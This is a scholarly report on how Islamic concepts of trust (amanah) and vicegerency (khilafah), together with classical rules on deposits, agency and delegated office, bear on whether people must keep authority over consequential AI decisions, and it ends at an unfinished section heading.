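# Amanah and khilafah as grounds for human accountability in Islamic AI ethics

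## The argument and the Islamic sources it draws on

Islamic AI ethics is the body of Muslim legal, theological and philosophical writing about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. A common argument in this writing is that God has given human beings a trust (*amanah*) and made them his vicegerents on earth (the role of *khilafah*), and that they will have to account to him for what they do in that position. On this view, they may therefore use machines but may not hand over important decisions to them, usually meaning decisions about medical treatment, criminal sentencing, hiring and lending, and sometimes the choice of targets in war.

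An amanah, in the ordinary sense, is something a person receives from another, holds on the giver's terms and must account for, such as money left with a neighbour for safekeeping. The argument about AI takes the word from a verse of the Qur'an (33:72) in which God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They decline it, and the human being accepts it. Commentators have long asked what exactly the trust consists of.

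Khilafah goes back to another verse (2:30), in which God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifah*, a vicegerent or successor, on earth. Commentators dispute whom this khalifah succeeds or represents. The English word "caliph" is the same word in its political sense. The caliphate began when Muhammad's followers chose a leader to succeed him in 632, and the Turkish parliament abolished its Ottoman form in 1924. The argument about AI concerns only the role of human beings on earth, so a Muslim can accept it without wanting a caliph.

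### How Islamic ethical reasoning works

The reasoning starts from the Qur'an, which Muslims hold to be the word of God, and the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Scholars grade these reports by the reliability of the people who passed them on. *Fiqh*, or jurisprudence, is the human work of deriving rulings from these texts. A ruling classes an act as obligatory, recommended, permitted, discouraged or forbidden. Where no settled ruling applies, a qualified jurist reasons independently to one, often by analogy with a settled case. This is called *ijtihad*, and nearly everything Muslims write about AI involves some of it because no classical jurist ruled on machine learning. A *fatwa* is a non-binding opinion that a qualified jurist (a *mufti*) gives in answer to a person's question.

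Jurists also use legal maxims, short rules that sum up many rulings. Three appear often in writing on AI: matters are judged by their purposes, no one may inflict or tolerate harm, and preventing harm comes before securing a benefit. The third, on its face, favours caution about any new technology.

The *maqasid al-shari'a*, the objectives of Islamic law, underlie the rulings and maxims. Classical jurists such as al-Ghazali (died 1111) and al-Shatibi (died 1388) counted five: the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. A *maslahah* is a benefit that the law recognises as a reason for a ruling, and its opposite, a harm, is a *mafsadah*. Authors who want to permit more automation rely on maslahah as heavily as cautious authors do on amanah.

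These five objectives are too broad to guide an engineer's design decisions directly. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) connect them to design rules in three stages. They begin with a general objective, such as the protection of intellect. They then derive an objective for digital technology, that AI should support people's moral reasoning openly and not covertly replace it. Finally, they use that objective to derive the purpose of a particular design rule, such as requiring a system to disclose its limits or to refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

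Benefits and harms often occur together, and jurists then use *muwazanat*, the method of weighing them against each other. AbuTaleb and colleagues give facial recognition as an example. Police say that it helps to find missing children, but China has used it to persecute Uyghurs, so a Muslim-majority country considering a ban has something to lose whether it bans the technology or allows it. Weighing does not apply to an act that Islamic law clearly forbids. AbuTaleb and colleagues set five conditions for a proper weighing, each with classical roots, but they describe the list of five as a contemporary arrangement.

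The last group of terms concerns persons. A *mukallaf* is someone under religious obligation (*taklif*), which requires being sane, adult and able to understand and choose. *Ahliyyah* is legal capacity, which covers both the capacity to hold rights and duties and the capacity to perform acts that have legal effect. An infant, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it. *Daman* is liability, the duty to compensate for a loss, and it is separate from sin. A careful man who trips and breaks his neighbour's jar owes the price of the jar, though he has done nothing sinful, while some sins create no duty to compensate anyone. The argument about AI moves between liability and responsibility for sin, and the shift is not always explicit.

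### Who speaks, and with what authority

No person or body can settle the matter for all Muslims. A judge's ruling binds the parties in court, and a state can turn a jurist's opinion into legislation, but a fatwa by itself is not legally binding. Among Twelver Shi'a, ordinary believers are supposed to follow a senior jurist of their choice, whose rulings bind only that jurist's followers.

Most of the writing on AI comes from individual academics in university journals, many of them in Malaysia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Independent institutes publish longer papers, such as the one AbuTaleb and colleagues wrote for the Yaqeen Institute, a research body with a large Muslim readership in North America. They present it modestly, as a method that leaves many questions to further ijtihad, and they warn non-specialists against drawing conclusions from the weighing of benefits and harms alone. Several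 states run fatwa offices, such as Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, that answer large numbers of questions from the public.

The international fiqh academies, where jurists from many countries deliberate and issue joint resolutions, have the widest reach. The best known is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, an organ of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which passed a resolution on AI in 2025. Jurists and Islamic banks take such resolutions seriously, but they do not bind individual Muslims or member states that choose to legislate otherwise. The view that AI must not decide is therefore held by particular Muslims, for reasons that other Muslims can examine, and attributing it to Islam as a whole is never quite accurate.

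### The argument in seven steps

Authors seldom lay the argument out in order, so the version below is this report's reconstruction from what several of them write. A *consequential decision* here means one that materially affects someone's life, rights, property or religious duties.

1. God gave human beings a trust and a vicegerency on earth.
2. Each person therefore answers for the power that he or she uses.
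3. Only a being with reason, will and religious obligation can hold the trust.
4. Machines are not such beings.
5. Whoever uses a machine therefore stays answerable for what it does.
6. Answering for a decision requires authority over it.
7. People must therefore keep authority over consequential decisions.

Many texts and authors support the first five steps. For the second, AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a famous hadith in which Muhammad calls every person a shepherd responsible for a flock, and they apply it to the developers and executives whose products shape how billions of people think. For the third and fourth, Din and Aslam (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Light of Islamic Jurisprudence*, quote the jurist Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328), who held that obligation falls only on someone with reason and knowledge of the command. They argue that because a machine lacks consciousness,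 all liability shifts to its creators, owners and regulators, which is the fifth step. AbuTaleb and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through the law of liability, which distinguishes the person who causes a harm directly from the person who causes it indirectly. Because both categories apply only to a mukallaf, AbuTaleb and colleagues trace every harm back to a programmer, a deployer or a user.

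The conclusion depends most on the sixth step, which authors argue for least often. The first five steps establish *answerability*, which means having to account for a decision before God and other people, whether or not anyone owes compensation. The conclusion is about *retained authority*, the power to make, refuse or reverse the decision, as opposed to taking the blame for it afterwards. Suppose a bank director declares that she will answer for every loan her software refuses and pay for every wrongful refusal, but gives no employee the power to overturn one. This satisfies the fifth step, because a human being answers for each refusal, and only the sixth gives a reason to say that the arrangement is wrong.

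Published work tends to move quickly from the claim that humans remain responsible for AI to the claim that humans must oversee it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Responsibility*, Razzaq and Razzaq (2026) first recommend that developers and institutions keep responsibility for what their systems do, and that every technological decision remain traceable to a human agent. A few paragraphs later they recommend "meaningful human oversight" of autonomous weapons, courts and medical decisions, because delegating such decisions entirely to machines undermines intention, accountability and human agency. They do not explain why a hospital that accepted full responsibility for its software would still need this oversight. *Conscience after Code* moves just as quickly from the claim that AI "cannot inherit moral authority" to a hierarchy in which technology remains an assistant to human agents.

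### What the literature is like

Amanah, khilafah and the maqasid usually appear together, though authors use them differently. Ibrahim (2026), in *Revelation and Artificial Intelligence*, a Malay-language article from Universiti Sains Islam Malaysia, connects them most closely. He reads the verse on the trust to mean that people remain the moral agents behind the design, use and effects of AI. He argues that obligation cannot pass to machines, because only humans have reason, free choice and intention. He also holds that people who lose control of AI, through excessive automation or uncritical dependence, have failed in the trust that came with khilafah (vicegerency). He tests particular uses of AI against the five maqasid (objectives). The protection of life, for example, rules out automated clinical decisions without human supervision.

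Razzaq and Razzaq distinguish more sharply between vicegerency, amanah and the maqasid. They derive the purpose of technology from vicegerency, arguing that it should help people act as stewards without displacing their judgement. They apply amanah to relations between people, so developers are trustees for those their systems affect, and whoever collects personal data holds it in trust. They use the maqasid to determine which practices to permit, restrict or forbid.

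Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, differ again in emphasis and rely mainly on the maqasid. They briefly mention vicegerency as the moral responsibility of stewardship and use amanah as a reason to object to mass surveillance. Their worry about automated decisions is also slightly different. When an algorithm takes over a critical choice, there is less human intention in it, and they hold that a morally significant act has to come from a conscious, deliberate choice.

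These three articles are fairly typical of the field in that they draw norms from texts and apply them to AI in general terms. Abdullah and Bashori (2026), in *Aligning AI with Islamic Values*, reviewed 104 publications from 2016 to 2025 in the Scopus database and pointed to the narrow scope of the research and a mismatch between universal principles and their implementation in Muslim society. An earlier review by Mohd Mahudin and Janon (2023), *The current landscape of ethical Artificial Intelligence in Islam*, found that writers defined the subject through a small set of concepts that has changed little since: the oneness of God, the maqasid, the legal maxims, the blocking of means to harm, and *falah*, or true success.

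Many of the pieces are short and similar. Din and Aslam cover the whole subject in nine pages, with a paragraph or two on each of the five objectives. The footnotes often cite the same few works, above all Elmahjub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), which argues that global standards for AI should draw on several ethical traditions, including the Islamic one. The footnotes need checking. Ibrahim credits Elmahjub with the statement that AI is only a tool, but his note cites an article by three other people. Din and Aslam give the same page reference for two different quotations from al-Shatibi, and do the same for two from Ibn Taymiyya.

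Empirical work is scarce. Ibrahim calls his study conceptual and says it examines no actual AI system, and Razzaq and Razzaq describe theirs as normative analysis without empirical data. *Al-Ghazali’s principle of trust (Amanah) as a framework for ethical AI governance* (2025), which applies amanah to the running of organisations, lists the lack of empirical evidence among its limitations. Kannike and Fahm present case studies on hospital diagnosis, Islamic investment and self-driving cars, but they name no hospital, firm or vehicle, so readers cannot check what happened. AbuTaleb and colleagues do better than most, because they discuss current models by name and cite measured error rates for legal research tools.

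Some of the argument is philosophical rather than legal. The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane has built an ethical theory around trusteeship, and *Islamic Ethics and the Trusteeship Paradigm* (Hashas and al-Khatib, 2021) collects studies of it. Some writers on AI now prefer this approach because, they argue, jurists developed the maqasid and the legal maxims to settle questions of law, not ethics.

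One of the few applied cases appears in *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026), which discusses software that infers the wishes of a patient who can no longer speak from that patient's past decisions, values and behaviour. Its supporters say that it predicts those wishes better than relatives, who do little better than chance. But in the Islamic framework that the paper describes, the patient's preferences do not settle the matter. A guardian has a duty to protect the patient's benefit within the law, a physician holds an amanah that is independent of what the family or the patient wants, and in complex cases the two must consult a jurist. Even a perfect prediction would leave all three with a decision to make, and the paper requires every morally significant act to be traceable to a mukallaf who answers for it before God.

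## Amanah: how a trust from God becomes answerability for decisions

The word *amanah* occurs in six verses of the Qur'an, and most of them concern ordinary dealings. One tells a borrower to repay a lender who has trusted him without a written contract (2:283). Two others praise believers who keep their trusts and promises (23:8 and 70:32). In 33:72, by contrast, God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. The human being takes it on, and the verse calls him very unjust and very ignorant. The next verse says that God will punish hypocrites and idolaters and turn in mercy to believers, so the trust is connected to judgement, though neither verse defines it.

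### What the commentators took the trust to be

Al-Tabari (died 923) collected the earliest Muslims' opinions about what the trust was. Some took it to be the religious obligations, which bring reward if fulfilled and punishment if not. Others took it to be the deposits and promises that people owe one another, chastity, or the ritual washing that nobody else can check. One report explains the verse through a story in which Adam, about to travel, asks the sky, the earth and the mountains to look after his children. They decline, Cain agrees, and Cain then kills his brother. Al-Tabari concluded that the word covers every trust in religion and every trust between people, since God did not single any out.

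Later commentators mostly understood the trust as religious obligation. Al-Qurtubi (died 1273) held that it covers all the duties of religion and attributed this view to the majority. Ibn Kathir (died 1373) thought that the early opinions did not really conflict, because they all meant accepting God's commands and prohibitions, along with reward or punishment for obeying or disobeying them.

Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1210) sharpened this reading by defining the trust as *taklif*, religious obligation, and describing obligation as a command to act against one's nature. He wrote that nobody asks a mountain to walk or the earth to rise. The heavens, earth and mountains only do what God made them to do, so obligation in this sense cannot apply to them. His account gives strong classical support to the argument that a machine cannot hold the trust, provided readers accept that a program, like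 a mountain, only does what it was made to do.

Other scholars took the trust to be reason. Al-Raghib al-Isfahani, who wrote a dictionary of Qur'anic terms around the eleventh century, preferred this view because people cannot know God, act justly or learn anything without reason. Al-Baydawi, a thirteenth-century commentator, thought the trust could be either reason or obligation. He also read the scene figuratively, taking the mountains' "refusal" to mean that they are naturally unfit for the trust and the human being's "carrying" to mean that he is capable of it.

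The classical commentaries less often define the trust as free choice, although al-Razi's account presupposes such choice. Modern authors state the connection outright. Abul A'la Mawdudi (died 1979), the South Asian commentator and political thinker, identified the trust with vicegerency and explained it through the human freedom to obey or disobey God.

A classical reading by al-Zamakhshari (died 1144) conflicts with the usual use of the verse. He pointed out that in Arabic, "carrying" a trust can mean keeping it and failing to hand it back. On this reading, the heavens and the earth refused to betray the trust and discharged it by obeying God, while the human being betrayed it. That would explain why the verse calls him unjust and ignorant. It also makes the verse a poor basis for human privilege over other things, including machines.

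The classical commentators largely agree that people will have to account for something, but none of the readings above says that a person must personally make every important decision. Hashas and al-Khatib observe that these commentators were not trying to build ethical theories from the Qur'an, and that Muslim scholars took up this work in response to the challenge of modernity. The verse is now used in an argument about delegation that its early readers did not have in mind. The argument may still be right, but it needs other texts to connect a general human trust to answerability for particular decisions.

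### Offices as trusts

The most useful of these texts is Qur'an 4:58, which commands people to deliver trusts to those entitled to them and to judge justly. Commentators connect it with the conquest of Mecca in 630, when Muhammad returned the key of the Ka'ba to the family that had kept it. Al-Tabari took the verse to address rulers, who must give their subjects the money and rights they are owed.

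Ibn Taymiyya based much of his treatise on government on this verse. He counted public offices among the trusts, so a ruler delivers a trust when he gives a post to the person best suited to it. Suitability has two parts, strength and trustworthiness. Strength means competence for the job, such as courage and skill in a commander, or knowledge and the ability to enforce rulings in a judge. Trustworthiness means fearing God more than people. Since few candidates have both, Ibn Taymiyya told rulers to decide which mattered more for each post. He preferred a brave sinner to a pious but weak man for war, and put honesty first for posts that involved keeping money.

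Software does not fear God, so on this account it could never be a fully suitable official. But Ibn Taymiyya was willing to give one quality priority over the other when the work required it, and a supporter of automation could argue that a program that sorts insurance claims more accurately than any clerk has the quality that matters for the job.

Two hadiths make the point about office more personal. The first, found in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, which Sunnis regard as the most reliable, says that everyone is a shepherd. Muhammad gives examples: the ruler over his people, a man over his family, a woman over her husband's house and children, a servant over his master's property. The servant doesn't own the property, but he answers for it because his master has put it in his care. The master still answers for the household in which the servant works.

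In the second hadith, from al-Bukhari, a man asks Muhammad when the last Hour will come. Muhammad replies that it will come when people lose the trust, which happens when they give authority to those unfit for it. Muslim's collection has a related report in which Abu Dharr, one of Muhammad's companions, asks for a government post. Muhammad tells him that he is weak and that the post is a trust, which will bring regret on the Day of Resurrection to anyone who does not take it rightfully and fulfil its duties. Abu Dharr was famous for his piety, so Muhammad was evidently not criticizing his character.

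Under these reports, part of the responsibility arises when an appointment is made. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system without finding out how often it fails has already done wrong under the second hadith, even if the system happens to work.

### What a depositary or an agent owes

Amanah also has a technical sense in fiqh. A person who keeps someone else's property with permission holds it as a trustee and does not pay for its loss unless he was negligent or broke the terms, whereas a thief pays however the loss happens. The simplest case is the *wadi'a*, a deposit for safekeeping. The depositary must look after the property as people normally look after things of that kind, leave it unused and return it on demand. If burglars take it from a properly locked house, the owner bears the loss. But if the property is a horse and the depositary had been riding it for pleasure, he must pay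 for its loss.

An agent (*wakil*), whom someone appoints to buy, sell, contract a marriage or litigate on his behalf, is also a trustee. For both roles, the jurists asked whether the trustee may pass the trust to someone else. The four Sunni schools answer as follows when the owner or principal has not permitted it.

| School | Passing on a deposit | Passing on an agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Allowed to members of the depositary's household | Not allowed, unless the principal told the agent to use his own judgement |
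| Maliki | Allowed to a wife or servant whom he habitually trusts with his own property | Allowed if the task is beneath him or too large for him |
| Shafi'i | Not allowed, even to family | Allowed if he cannot do the task or it is unsuitable for him; if there is too much work, only for the excess |
| Hanbali | Allowed to those who usually look after his own property | Allowed in much the same cases as among the Shafi'is; reports from Ibn Hanbal differ about tasks that he could do himself |

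A depositary who hands the deposit to an outsider becomes liable for it, even if the outsider is careful and the loss is an accident, because handing it over was itself the fault. Emergencies are an exception. In Hanafi law, a depositary whose house is on fire may hand the deposit to a neighbour, and in Shafi'i law, one who has to travel and cannot find the owner may give it to a judge.

The Shafi'i rule looks the strictest, but al-Nawawi (died 1277) allowed the depositary to use helpers to carry the deposit to a safe place as long as it stayed under his control. A porter counts as a helper while the depositary is watching him, but becomes a new depositary if he takes the deposit home.

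The Hanafi rules on agency are even closer to the problem of automated decisions. Al-Marghinani (died 1197) explained that an agent may not appoint a substitute because the principal approved of the agent's own judgement, and people differ in judgement. But a contract that the substitute makes in the agent's presence is valid, because the judgement the principal wanted was present. The contract is also valid if the agent fixed the price beforehand and the substitute closed the deal alone, since the price was the part that needed judgement. Later Hanafis disputed whether the agent's presence is enough, and most held that he must also approve the contract. The same school forbids a judge to appoint a deputy unless the ruler has authorised it.

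A bank loan officer who sets the lending criteria and lets software apply them resembles the agent who fixed the price, while an officer who always accepts the software's output resembles the agent who is merely in the room. The comparison is imperfect because the substitute in these rules is a person who can make a contract, and a program may be more like the porter or the locked box. But the test in these rules is whether a trustee still provides what he was chosen to provide, and that is a better test than whether a human was involved.

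### The moral word in writing on AI

Recent articles on amanah and AI mostly don't discuss these rules and use amanah in its moral sense. Serevan, for instance, treats it as a virtue of leaders, a kind of psychological contract in which a leader guides and protects subordinates and meets obligations without needing supervision. The article also cites 33:72 for the idea that betraying a trust amounts to betraying God, but that idea is much closer to 8:27.

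The Malaysian researchers Abu Bakar, Hussin and colleagues (2025) are more systematic in *Merekonstruksi Etika Kecerdasan Buatan Melalui Nilai Ihsan dan Amanah dalam Al-Quran*. They use thematic exegesis, which means gathering everything the Qur'an says on a subject and interpreting it together. Using a concordance, they found the six verses on amanah and thirteen places that mention *ihsan*, or doing what is good and excellent. They consulted two classical commentaries and a modern one, sorted the verses into themes and connected each theme with AI.

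They draw five themes from the six verses on amanah. They take human responsibility from 33:72 and conclude that people must run algorithms openly and fairly. They read 4:58, which concerns government, as requiring transparent decisions and the transfer of responsibility to suitable and competent parties. Verse 8:27 forbids betrayal, which they extend to the misuse of personal data and to machine decisions that oppress people. The remaining themes are the character of believers and honesty in transactions, for which they use 2:283 to call for integrity in financial technology and blockchain.

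The collection of verses is useful, but there is little argument connecting them to their applications. Readers who already think that algorithms should be transparent will find a verse to support them, but 4:58 does not settle whether some algorithms should stay secret, for example to prevent fraud. Abu Bakar and colleagues define *daman* (liability) as moral and legal responsibility for the use of technology, without discussing what a depositary owes. They also credit al-Qurtubi with the view that the trust consists of reason, freedom of choice and the ability to create. He said he preferred to interpret it as the duties of religion as a whole, and the ability to create sounds like a modern addition. Abu Bakar and colleagues acknowledge that two values are too few for a complete ethics of AI, and that their framework still needs to be tested on cases.

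*Conscience after Code*, by the Pakistani scholars Rehman and Khalid, argues that external controls such as regulation, audits and technical safeguards can deter abuse and make decisions traceable, but cannot make anyone sincere or just. That requires *taqwa*, consciousness of God, which restrains a person even when nobody is watching. Their best example is fasting. Anyone can drink a glass of water in private during Ramadan and still appear pious, so the person who refrains does so on inward authority. Rehman and Khalid deny moral authority to AI because such authority involves intention and self-restraint before God.

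They acknowledge the objection that conscience is unreliable and that people often mistake their desires for convictions. They answer that they mean a conscience trained by revelation, worship and regular self-examination, and that such a conscience also needs outward rules. They support regulation and object only to treating it as sufficient. This position is reasonable, but it leaves a practical difficulty, because a bank can check whether an employee has the power to overturn a decision but has no way to check the employee's taqwa.

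Rehman and Khalid's distinction between assistance and substitution matters most for delegation. A translation tool may help a reader understand, and a decision-support system may organise the facts, but neither should replace the person's judgement. They add that an official's presence does not solve the problem if the official ratifies whatever the machine proposes, because oversight requires independent judgement and real freedom to refuse. This is close to the majority Hanafi view about the agent who is present, though they reach it through conscience rather than the law of agency.

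Conscience alone does not fully support their conclusion. Suppose a devout hospital director examines her own motives, studies the evidence and decides that a program allocates beds more fairly than her tired staff do. She has acted from a formed conscience, and she has substituted the program for her staff's judgment. Arguing that she was wrong requires a further reason for keeping the individual decisions with people.

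### Abderrahmane's philosophy of trusteeship

*Entrustment Ethics and Secularism* (Zatari, 2022) reviews the two 2021 volumes in which Taha Abderrahmane (born 1944; also spelled Abdurrahman) set out his theory of trusteeship most fully.

Abderrahmane starts from the claim that modern people have separated ethics from faith in two ways. Secular moralists kept ethics without religion, while others, among whom he counts both Salafis and Protestants, reduced religion to commands without the values behind them. He blames this separation for much of the corruption of the present world, and his theory aims to undo it. *Taha Abderrahmane's Trusteeship Paradigm* (Hashas, 2015) describes the theory as an ethics that overcomes divisions such as those between religion and politics and between the divine and the secular.

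Abderrahmane then replaces the social contract with a covenant. In European contract theories, people agree with one another on the terms of living together. In a covenant, one of the parties is God, and Abderrahmane thinks any contract between people should start from that covenant. He finds three covenants in the Qur'an, each preparing people for the next.

The covenant of testimony comes from 7:172–174, where God brings the descendants of Adam before him and asks whether he is their Lord, and they testify that he is. Through this covenant people know God and receive an original moral disposition (*fitra*). The covenant of entrustment comes from 33:72–73, the verses on the trust, and establishes what people are responsible for, which Abderrahmane takes to be everything in the world. The covenant of transmission comes from 33:7–8, where God takes a pledge from the prophets. They pass on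 commands, show by example how to live, and remind people of the first covenant. The order of the covenants matters because a person first knows God, then his own responsibilities, and comes to know himself only through these. In *Unlocking the Covenant in the Qur’an*, Sayed (2025) sums up this picture of the human being as witness, trustee and transmitter.

Under the covenant of entrustment, Abderrahmane holds that only God owns anything and that people have an entrusted right to what they hold. John Locke, by contrast, treated property as a natural right. A trustee, unlike an owner, needs the owner's permission to give a thing away. If the same holds for authority, a judge does not own her power to sentence people, and she cannot hand it to a machine simply because she no longer wants to use it.

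Abderrahmane applies this to technology in his reply to the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that modern technology demands a new ethics of responsibility. Abderrahmane objects that Jonas looked to an authoritarian system to carry that responsibility, and asks how brutality could civilise anyone. He expects trusteeship to work better because people who know that God has entrusted them with things also know their duties towards technology, become more cautious and lose their greed for possession. This is a prediction about how believers behave, and Zatari reports no evidence for it.

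*Islamic Ethics and AI* (2025), by Ali, Bouzoubaa, Gelli, Hamzi and Khan, applies the philosophy to AI in preference to the maqasid. *Muslims and the Machine* (2026), an essay from Amaliah, a media site for Muslim women, explains these scholars' three covenants as responsibility towards God, knowledge and creation, and uses them to judge everyday uses of AI. Responsibility for knowledge means checking religious claims that a chatbot may have invented. Responsibility for creation includes considering the water that data centres consume, and the essay cites Muhammad's disapproval of wasting water in ritual washing, even beside a flowing river.

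These covenants differ slightly from Abderrahmane's as Zatari presents them. Abderrahmane's third covenant concerns the example of the prophets, and responsibility for knowledge is at best one aspect of it. The change makes the scheme easier to apply to AI but removes the part that was supposed to teach people how to act.

Amaliah also gives the example of a woman who pastes a friend's private messages into a chatbot to ask how she should reply. The friend gave her those messages on certain terms, and she has passed them to a company without permission. The essay bases its argument on the hadith that private gatherings are a trust, but it could equally have cited the medieval jurists' rule on handing a deposit to an outsider.

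Abderrahmane has Muslim critics as well as followers. *Critique of Taha Abderrahmane’s Philosophy of Trustworthiness* (2024) examines his project part by part and finds contradictions and political motives, including a confusion of religion with politics. A more basic difficulty is that Abderrahmane promises an ethics that people can accept whatever their religious commitment, yet its first step is testimony to God. A secular engineer might agree that she should treat her powers as if she held them in trust, but she would not accept that anyone had entrusted them to her. This matters because the terms of a trust depend on who gave it.

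### Does answering for a decision require authority over it?

None of these uses of amanah justifies the sixth step of the general argument, that answering for a decision requires authority over it. The most damaging counterexample comes from the tradition itself. The hadith of the shepherd begins with the ruler, who answers for his people even though he appoints judges, governors and tax collectors to decide thousands of cases he never hears about. If a ruler can delegate this much to officials and remain answerable, it is hard to see why replacing them with software would change that.

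The law of deposit also shows that a person can be fully responsible for something he no longer controls. A depositary who hands the owner's jar to a stranger loses control of it and becomes more liable as a result.

Someone who answers for a decision must be able to explain why it was made and, if the reasons were bad, to put it right. Otherwise he is only liable for the damage. Rulers in the Islamic tradition could answer for delegated decisions because they supervised the people they delegated to. According to one report, the caliph Umar (died 644) asked his companions whether he would have done his duty if he appointed the best man he knew and ordered him to be just. They said yes, but Umar said he also had to check whether the man had done what he ordered.

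Al-Mawardi (died 1058), the jurist who gave the classic account of Sunni government, turned this attitude into rules. A ruler must oversee affairs himself and not rely on delegation while he pursues pleasure, or even worship, because a trustworthy man may turn traitor. He may appoint a vizier with general powers, but he must review the vizier's acts, confirm the sound ones and correct the others. A company that cannot find out why its software refused an applicant, and cannot change the outcome, could not meet this standard.

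The reply therefore saves part of the sixth step, but less than most authors want. Al-Mawardi limited the ruler's power to correct his vizier. The ruler may reverse an appointment or recall an army, but if the vizier has properly carried out a judgement or spent money where it was due, the ruler may not undo it because he would have judged differently. The ruler answers for the whole community, yet he does not have the final decision in every case. He has authority over who decides, under what rules, and what happens when they go wrong. The equivalent for AI is authority over the system, which can still allow it to decide many cases on its own.

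It also matters whether anyone can repair a mistake. Someone whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan can appeal and get it a month later, perhaps with compensation. An appeal cannot reverse a killing or an amputation, so the correction has to come before the act. The reply does support human authority over individual cases when the decision is irreversible, but these decisions are far fewer than all consequential ones.

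Understanding is a less certain dividing line. Umar could not look into a governor's mind, and officials often give reasons they thought of afterwards. A scoring rule with ten published factors is easier to explain than an experienced judge's impression of a witness. If applied evenly, the demand for understanding would count against some human experts as well as opaque systems. Better explanations do not remove one difference, however. Umar's governor was himself a shepherd who answered to God for his decisions, so there were two people to hold to account. On the view that machines cannot hold the trust, whoever delegates to one answers alone, which is a reason to supervise it more closely than Umar supervised his governors.

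Under the hadith on unfit authority, a user who cannot judge whether a system is fit for the work should not give it the work, and he answers for that choice if he does. A careless user therefore cannot use the reply to excuse himself by saying that he never understood the system.

The rules on agency provide a second reason for keeping some decisions with people. A patient who chooses a particular surgeon, or a family that asks a respected elder to arbitrate, wants that person's judgement. Under al-Marghinani's principle, the surgeon may not substitute another person's judgement, or presumably a machine's, however well she could explain and correct the result. But this reason no longer applies if the patient agrees to the substitution, because the rules protect the terms on which people grant authority, and people can choose different terms.

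This explains more clearly what is wrong at the bank whose director accepts the blame for every refusal but lets no employee overturn one. Her readiness to pay does not give a wrongly refused applicant the loan. If she published the criteria, checked the results and gave a competent employee the power to reverse mistakes, she would meet al-Mawardi's standard, even if the software still refused most applications before anyone had read them.

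## Khilafah: what human vicegerency says about authority

Vicegerency seems a better basis than the trust for keeping decisions with people, because a vicegerent governs on another's behalf, while looking after a neighbour's property gives no power over anybody. But the singular *khalifah* occurs in only two verses of the Qur'an, one about Adam and one about David, and Muslims have long disagreed about what it means in Adam's case.

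In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is placing a khalifah on earth. They ask whether he will put someone there who spreads corruption and sheds blood, while they praise and sanctify him. God answers that he knows what they do not. He then teaches Adam all the names (2:31), shows the angels the things named and asks for their names. The angels reply that they know only what he has taught them. Adam tells them the names, and God commands them to bow to Adam.

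In 38:26, God tells David that he has made him a khalifah on earth. David must therefore judge between people truthfully and not follow his desires, which would lead him away from God's path. The command comes just after a man complains to David that his brother, who owns ninety-nine ewes, wants his only one. David rules in the man's favour, then realises that God has been testing him, and asks for forgiveness.

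The verse about David plainly concerns authority, because it contains an instruction to a judge. In the verse about Adam, God mentions no ruling or judging, so commentators had to work out what the khalifah was for.

### Successor or deputy

The Arabic root of "khilafah" refers to coming after someone. A son who takes over his father's shop is his father's khalifah, and so is an assistant who minds the shop while the owner is away. "Khalifah" can therefore be translated as either "successor" or "deputy".

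The earliest commentators mostly took khalifah to mean "successor". Liew's *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah* cites a study by the historian Wadad al-Qadi of exegetes from the Umayyad period (661–750), including Mujahid, Muqatil and Sufyan al-Thawri. She found that they generally took the khalifah to be Adam or humankind, who had replaced the jinn or the angels on earth. Most of them did not connect the verse with the ruler, although they had a political reason to do so, since the Umayyad caliphs liked to call themselves God's khalifah.

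*The Concept of Khilafah According to Selected Sunni and Shi'i Qur'anic Commentaries* (Fadzli Adam, 2001) sets out the wider range of opinion that al-Tabari recorded. In one report, Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad, said that the jinn lived on earth first and shed blood there until God created Adam to take their place. Ibn Zayd objected that nobody had lived on earth before Adam. Al-Hasan al-Basri (died 728) thought the word meant Adam's descendants, with each generation succeeding the last. Ibn Ishaq took it to mean simply someone who settles on the earth, a reading al-Tabari rejected.

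Al-Tabari also drew a different meaning from reports attributed to Ibn Abbas and Ibn Mas'ud, another companion of Muhammad. In this reading, the khalifah represents God "in judging among My creatures". Al-Tabari limited this role to Adam and whoever takes his place in obeying God and judging justly, and he attributed the killing that the angels foresaw to other people.

The title *khalifat Allah*, "God's deputy", entered commentaries on the verse later. Liew finds it from the twelfth century onwards in al-Baghawi, Ibn al-Jawzi, al-Razi and al-Qurtubi, who described Adam as carrying out God's rulings, commands and punishments. Theologians and jurists listed much the same duties for a caliph. Al-Qurtubi went furthest, treating 2:30 as the basis for appointing a ruler whom people must obey. Liew thinks these scholars shared a vocabulary with the jurists who wrote about the caliphate, and that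 this vocabulary affected how they read the Qur'an. He does not think they were writing propaganda for the caliphate.

Ibn Kathir quoted al-Qurtubi's discussion of rulers but preferred to read khalifah as humankind, one generation following another. Like al-Tabari, he excluded those who spread corruption from the term. He took the verse about David as a command to everyone in authority to judge justly, whereas al-Tabari had read it as God appointing David in place of the prophet before him.

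Some Shi'i authors limited the role to one person in each age. Ismaili Gnosis' *Imamat as the Eternal Sunnah of Allah (Part 1)* discusses the Fatimid missionary al-Naysaburi, who read 2:30 as proof that there must always be a divinely appointed imam. He added that people cannot choose this imam by consultation, since God did not leave the choice even to the sinless angels.

The argument about AI requires both that the khalifah is God's deputy and that every human being is a khalifah. Classical commentators who applied the word to humankind usually took it to mean successor, while those who took it to mean God's deputy usually had Adam, the prophets and just rulers in mind. On al-Tabari's account, an unjust human judge would not be God's representative, so a decision would not have the authority of vicegerency just because a human being made it.

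### The case against "God's vicegerent"

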